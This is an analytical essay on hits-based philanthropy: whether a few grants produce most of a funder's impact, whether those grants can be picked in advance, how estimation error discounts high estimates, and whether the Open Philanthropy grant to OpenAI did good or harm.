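Longtermist funders have no measure of impact comparable to a user count. A grant to reduce the risk of human extinction might matter enormously even if no one can identify a person it helped. In the best-known attempt to follow up such grants, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere looked for evidence of what two rounds of grants from the Long-Term Future Fund had achieved.

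Sempere graded 23 grants, worth $803,650 in total, at least two years after the fund had made them, and left out another five because of possible conflicts of interest. To grade them, Sempere did a quick search of Google and two web forums where many of the grantees write. Six grants had gone better than expected, five about as expected and six worse, including three that Sempere called unsuccessful. Sempere found too little information to judge the remaining six, which had received 36% of the money. Some grantees with little trace online turned out to have produced work that was unpublished or hard to find, so a lack of information didn't mean that a grant had failed.

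One of the grants that beat expectations gave $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Average views per new video had risen from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere thought the cost per view was very low, but wrote that the grant's value probably depends on whether the videos lead people to become researchers or donors, or change society more broadly, which view counts don't measure.

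These grades don't measure how concentrated the impact was, because they compare each grant with its own goals rather than with other grants. A small workshop that draws twice its expected audience gets a better grade than a research project that falls short of an extremely ambitious goal, even if the project achieves a thousand times as much. A commenter on the review noted that the results were consistent with a single grant having produced 99% of the impact, and that this grant might even be among those that disappointed. Sempere agreed that leaving out each grant's total value was a weakness.

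The sample is also too small to reliably include rare successes. If one grant in a hundred is a hit, the chance that 23 grants include none is 0.99^23, or about 79%. For the 17 grants with enough information to grade, the chance is 84%. A reviewer would need to follow up 69 grants to have an even chance of including one hit, and 299 to have a 95% chance. The Long-Term Future Fund's 820 grants would be enough if the reviewer could recognise a hit and enough time had passed for it to show.

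There appears to be no later public review that grades a whole round of the fund's grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund doesn't appear to have published an evaluation of what its grants achieved, and neither fund seems to have estimated how much of its impact comes from its best grants. One reason may be that evaluators don't want to embarrass people. Sempere kept the grant-by-grant assessments private, partly because many grantees are individuals who took a reasonable risk, and a mistaken public verdict could hurt them. That is a good reason not to publish names, but a fund could still publish the distribution of its results.

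### Coefficient Giving's own examples

Coefficient Giving names three of its hits:

- **Protein design.** In 2017 it made the first of several large grants to David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which wanted to use machine learning to design proteins. The laboratory's tools are now standard in the field, and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.
- **Housing reform.** It was the first major funder of the "Yes In My Backyard" movement, which campaigns for looser planning rules so that more homes get built. The movement has since won reforms in California and New York City.
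- **Cage-free campaigns.** From 2016 it paid for campaigns that pressed food companies to stop using the worst forms of confinement for farm animals. More than 2,700 companies have made cage-free commitments, which Coefficient Giving credits with improving the lives of over 250 million birds a year.

It also lists disappointments. Its grants for gene drives, a technique for spreading a genetic change through wild mosquitoes, have advanced the science but haven't yet saved any lives. These include the grant to Target Malaria, which staff once considered among the most promising in their portfolio. After the Covid-19 pandemic, Coefficient Giving funded advocacy to increase US spending on pandemic preparedness, but most of the proposed money was never approved. Many of its science grants led to completed research that made little difference to the field.

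Admitting to failures makes the list of successes more credible, but Coefficient Giving doesn't say how many grants it chose these examples from or how the rest performed. The hits also have no common unit, so comparing them would mean deciding how many hens' lives are worth one new apartment in San Francisco, or one step towards a vaccine. It would be just as difficult to work out how much each grant contributed, because Baker was already a leader in protein design before the 2017 grant, and the housing reforms needed thousands of activists and a majority of legislators. The three hits might account for most of what Coefficient Giving has achieved, or they might only be the easiest successes to describe.

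## Whether the big successes can be recognised in advance

Even if the best tenth of a funder's grants do 80% of the good, choosing grants carefully works better than choosing them at random only if proposals differ in expected impact and the funder can judge the difference before spending the money.

### How much charities differ beforehand

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, thinks that people in the effective altruism movement exaggerate how much charities differ in cost-effectiveness, with some claiming differences of thousands of times. He suspects that many charities differ by at most 10 to 100 times in the expected value of an extra dollar, and by less than five times within a single field. These are differences between the estimates someone would reach after years of studying the charities. They exclude obviously pointless charities and allow for some that do harm.

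Charities' results can differ far more than their expected results. Tomasik points out that if charities bought lottery tickets, the winners would be a million times as effective as the losers, but nobody could have picked the winners in advance. So heavy-tailed outcomes are not evidence against his view.

One of Tomasik's main arguments is that charities have many side effects, and a charity that excels at its main task rarely excels at everything else. Suppose charity A scores 1,000 on its main task and charity B scores 1. On three other kinds of impact, such as training staff or inspiring donors, A scores 10, 40 and −20, while B scores 0.5, 6.5 and −1. The totals are 1,030 and 7, so A is about 147 times as good as B overall, rather than 1,000 times.

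Other people's behaviour narrows the gap further. An outstanding charity can usually find other donors, so one more donation changes less. Supporters also move between causes. If 5% of the people who join a useless cause later move to a valuable one, recruiting for the useless cause is worth roughly 5% as much as recruiting for the valuable one. A donor who seems to have found an astonishingly good idea has probably either overlooked a problem or is not the only person who thought of it.

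*Why Charities Might Differ in Effectiveness by Many Orders of Magnitude* (2014), a reply to Tomasik, argues that many of the factors that determine a charity's effectiveness multiply. A charity that becomes twice as good at logistics gets twice as much out of everything else it does. In a simulation, each charity had ten qualities with random scores from 0 to 10. Adding the scores put most charities close to 50, while multiplying them produced differences of many orders of magnitude. Side effects might also grow in proportion to the main effect, which would preserve a thousandfold gap between charities. For example, twice as many mosquito nets should lead to twice as much extra schooling.

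Tomasik agreed in the comments that abilities multiply, but said that donors already give more to the most able people. He thought that effects on the world mostly add rather than multiply because, for example, no charity can double the amount of peace. The reply's author doubted that donors know enough to close the gaps. Neither offered data, but Tomasik conceded that donors may be overlooking gains by a factor of tens to hundreds.

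If expected impact is lognormal and 95% of charities fall within a hundredfold range, sigma is about 1.2 and the best tenth account for about 46% of the total, so a funder could gain a lot by choosing well. Within a single field, a fivefold range gives a sigma of about 0.4, and the best tenth account for only 19%. On Tomasik's figures, a funder therefore gains much more by choosing the right field than by choosing the right grants within it.

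Longtermist funders may be an exception. Tomasik finds extreme cost-effectiveness slightly more plausible where few donors share the underlying values, as with work on the far future. Eight years after writing his essay, he still thought it was basically correct, but said differences in cost-effectiveness could be somewhat larger if a small group of people will have far more influence on the future than everyone else, and if those people can be identified in advance and aren't already famous.

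### What a high estimate is worth

Suppose that grants really do differ, with a sigma of 1.5 in log impact, and that the funder's estimates contain errors just as large. The errors are as likely to be too low as too high. One proposal looks 100 times as good as the median grant. Its expected value is much lower than that:

1. Because the errors vary as much as the grants do, the best guess on a log scale is halfway between the estimate and the median. Halfway between 1 and 100 is 10.
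2. The remaining uncertainty has a sigma of about 1.06. Since impact could exceed 10 by more than it could fall short, the mean is about 1.75 times higher, or 17.5 times the median.
3. The average grant is itself worth about 3.1 times the median, so the proposal is worth about 5.7 times the average grant.

Although the estimates are unbiased overall, the highest ones disproportionately have large upward errors. The table shows how this effect depends on the size of the errors. The last column gives the share of all impact that comes from the 10% of proposals with the highest estimates.

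| Sigma of the errors | Expected value of a grant that looks 100 times the median | Compared with the average grant | Share of the top-ranked 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 times the median | 32 times | 59% |
| 0.5 | 71 times | 23 times | 56% |
| 1.5 | 17.5 times | 5.7 times | 41% |
| 3 | 6 times | 2 times | 27% |

Even poor estimates are useful. When their errors are twice as large as the real differences between grants, the top-ranked tenth of grants still does 27% of the good, compared with 10% for a tenth chosen at random. But a funder that took its estimates literally would badly overstate its impact.

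How far to trust an extreme estimate also depends on the tail of the impact distribution. Suppose estimation errors have a sigma of 1.5 and a grant looks 10,000 times as good as the median. If impact is lognormal with sigma 1.5, the grant is worth about 175 times the median. If impact follows a Pareto with alpha 1.11, it is worth about 2,500 times the median, because under a power law a funder should divide every very high estimate by the same factor of about four. Funders can't tell from their own estimates which case they are in. *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law* explains that errors make a tail look fatter than it is.

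Coefficient Giving suspects that its models and intuitions are "more often optimistic than pessimistic", and adds that failed long shots have real costs. It concludes that uncertainty can be a practical reason to favour lower-risk grants even when a riskier one has a higher expected value on paper. The arithmetic supports this, since a well-studied grant with an error of only 0.5 needs to look about 21 times as good as the median to match the uncertain grant that looks 100 times as good. A funder that has already corrected its estimates this way has no reason to mark down risky grants again, except for the costs of failure.

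Coefficient Giving has its staff forecast each grant's odds of success and check the forecasts later, to improve its judgement. It also says the link between past performance and future results is one of its most consistent findings. If that is right, a grantee's record can partly predict a grant's impact, though the funder gives no figures for how well.

### Safe choices and lotteries

Selection can also make things worse. In Sempere's review of the Long-Term Future Fund, about a third of the gradable grants beat expectations. Sempere thought this success rate might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk, but one commenter's first reaction was that so many successes meant it wasn't taking enough.

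The commenter worried that reviewers might favour projects that look typical or fairly safe, and so exclude the upper tail of the distribution. However well they chose among the rest, their grants might then do less good on average than grants picked at random from all the applications. The commenter thought this implausible for the Long-Term Future Fund, at least if the random selection included the applications that the fund rejects at first sight.

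In a rough calculation where impact across all applications is lognormal with sigma 2, the best tenth of applications account for 76% of the total impact. If reviewers rejected all of that tenth, the applications they funded would need to average nearly four times the impact of the remaining pool just to match a lottery among all applications. If they rejected only the best 1%, they would need to average about 1.6 times the impact of the remaining pool.

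In *How many hits does hits based giving get*, Wildeford wrote that bad selection could turn hits-based giving into "random giving", with results close to those of the average project in the field. That average project may do less good than the best charities already known in global health, even if the field also contains superb projects that the funder can't find. The commenter's worry was that an overcautious funder could do even worse than random selection.

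A funder can't tell from a disappointing record alone what caused it. Suppose, the commenter wrote, that a funder expects the best fifth of its grants to produce 80% of the impact and later finds that they produced 50%. The tail may be lighter than the funder thought, its reviewers may be missing the outliers, or it may have been unlucky. If the cause is luck, the funder might do better to spend less time on borderline applications and more on attracting good ones.

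### Backing grants without consensus

Decisions by committee are one reason unusual projects go unfunded. Karnofsky argued in the 2016 essay that a compromise between many people with different views will probably be reasonable, but is unlikely to have an extraordinarily high upside. Open Philanthropy therefore hoped to leave most decisions about a cause to the person who knew it best. Coefficient Giving still takes this view, although senior leaders must formally approve its grants. It once approved a proposal within three days of submission.

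The Survival and Flourishing Fund's system similarly favours, in general, projects that excite at least one recommender, rather than projects that excite all of them. In the round described in *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), twelve recommenders advised Jaan Tallinn. Each recommender specified how valuable additional money would be to each applicant, and Tallinn specified how much he valued deferring to each recommender. Software combined these judgements into suggested grants, which Tallinn could adjust.

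Six recommenders worked in a main track and three in each of two others, one concerned with freedom and one with fairness. Of the 80 organisations in the published list, 54 got a recommendation from only one track, and three got one from every track. Some of this disagreement is deliberate, since the tracks had different concerns. Recommenders can also publicly disown a grant without blocking it. Two did so for the Charter Cities Institute, which still received a recommendation of $119,000, all from the freedom track.

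This procedure has a drawback, because the most enthusiastic recommender may be the one who has made the largest mistake. Averaging several people's assessments reduces the error. If six people's errors are independent and each have a sigma of 1.5, the error in their average has a sigma of about 0.6. A grant that the group, on average, rates at 100 times the median is then worth about 61 times the median, compared with 17.5 times if only one person has assessed it. The case against consensus is stronger when the enthusiast knows something the others can't easily learn than when everyone is guessing from the same application.

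### How many grants to make

If nobody can tell in advance which grants will succeed most, a funder can still improve its best result by making more grants. A simple model of hits-based giving treats each grant's impact as an independent draw from an exponential distribution and counts only the best grant in each cause. The expected impact of the best of n grants is the average grant's impact multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. That sum is 2.9 for 10 grants and 5.2 for 100, so ten times as many grants improve the expected best result by a factor of only 1.8.

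The exponential distribution isn't heavy-tailed, though, and heavier tails give very different results. The table shows how much the typical (median) best result improves.

| Distribution of impact | From 10 to 100 grants | From 100 to 1,000 grants |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |
| Lognormal, sigma 2 | 6.9 times | 4.4 times |
| Pareto, alpha 1.11 | 7.7 times | 7.9 times |

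Under the Pareto, each tenfold increase in the number of grants makes the best result about eight times as large. Under the lognormal, the gains shrink but remain substantial.

The model was meant to show that a funder looking for hits should spread its money across causes. If outcomes are exponentially distributed, each cause should get money in proportion to the average impact of its grants, so a cause whose grants have twice the impact gets twice as many. But if outcomes follow a Pareto distribution with alpha 1.11, the funder should concentrate its money instead. A cause whose outcomes are twice as large as another's should then get about a thousand times as many grants, because each additional grant there loses little value as their number grows.

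Counting only the best grant also makes little sense with exponential outcomes, where the best of 100 grants does only about 5% of the total good. If a funder counts every grant, making ten times as many equally promising grants raises the expected total tenfold, however heavy the tail is. The tail affects how reliably the funder gets that total. In practice, a funder that makes ten times as many grants may also have to accept weaker proposals and spend less time on each.

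### Grants that do harm

A bold funder could also pay for something very damaging. In *Counterproductive Altruism* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo and Alexandra Oprea argue that the usual reasons for expecting a few enormous successes are also reasons for expecting a few enormous harms. One of their new arguments is that someone who takes on an important goal may crowd out a more capable person. If the first person fails where the second would have succeeded, the harm is as large as the success would have been.

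They conclude that funders should judge a type of project by its worst examples as well as its best. A type of project could do harm overall even if nearly every example does some good. Preventing someone else's disastrous project could also be a hit.

*Counterproductive Altruism* also argues that a project's effectiveness is the product of many factors, which makes very large values more likely. This is a reason to expect large benefits but not, by itself, large harms, since multiplying positive factors never gives a negative result. Doubt about whether a project helps or hurts needs a separate reason, and it can greatly reduce a grant's expected value. If a grant has a 70% chance of doing a certain amount of good and a 30% chance of doing equal harm, its expected value is only 40% of that amount.

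A grant to OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, shows how hard it can be to tell whether a grant did good or harm. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a non-profit research lab. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other member, oversee work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership. It thought that if AI capable of transforming society arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important. It was willing to spend a lot for a small chance of a very large impact.

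The grant also fits Karnofsky's claim in the 2016 essay that avoiding grants to friends and close contacts would mean missing some of the best chances of a hit. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this, but readers can't tell from the disclosure whether the relationships gave Karnofsky better information or made him view OpenAI more favourably than the evidence justified.

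Critics objected almost immediately. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the grant was larger than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined, and argued that OpenAI's real gain was an endorsement. Later critics said that the grant had encouraged people to work at OpenAI and may have sped up the development of dangerous AI. They also thought it had bought little influence, since the board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023 but he returned within days. Karnofsky had left the board by then.

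Before that dispute, Karnofsky defended the grant in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He agreed that faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare and is bad, other things being equal. But he thought OpenAI had set some useful precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whichever company would have taken its place. He called the claim that OpenAI had done net harm "highly debatable", and said the grant was a separate question because it had bought a role in early decisions.

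People also disagree about how much difference the money made. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one participant who had reviewed messages from 2016 and spoken to Karnofsky thought there was effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. They thought it would more probably have had to raise money again sooner. Another participant compared research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million per draw, with perhaps a 1% chance of a winner each time. On those illustrative numbers, $30 million would raise a laboratory's chance of at least one breakthrough by 26 percentage points if it had no other money, but by only about one point if it already had $300 million. If OpenAI could easily have raised the money elsewhere, the grant did little to speed up AI, and its value depends almost entirely on what Karnofsky achieved on the board.

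Some people still support the idea of reducing risk from inside OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) explained his decision to join the non-profit's board and its safety committee. He doesn't think OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, but he believes OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it does what the situation requires.

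Coefficient Giving generally guards against harmful grants by considering the worst plausible case as well as the best. It looks for projects where even partial success would be valuable and the worst case is acceptable. Karnofsky told Patel that the funder tries hard to understand the downsides before making large grants or entering new causes, but that its goal is "not to avoid harm at all costs".

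This should rule out some bad bets, but only if the funder thinks of the right worst case. When Open Philanthropy published its reasons for the OpenAI grant, it did not discuss whether the money might speed up dangerous AI, and it described general support for OpenAI as likely to be beneficial in itself.
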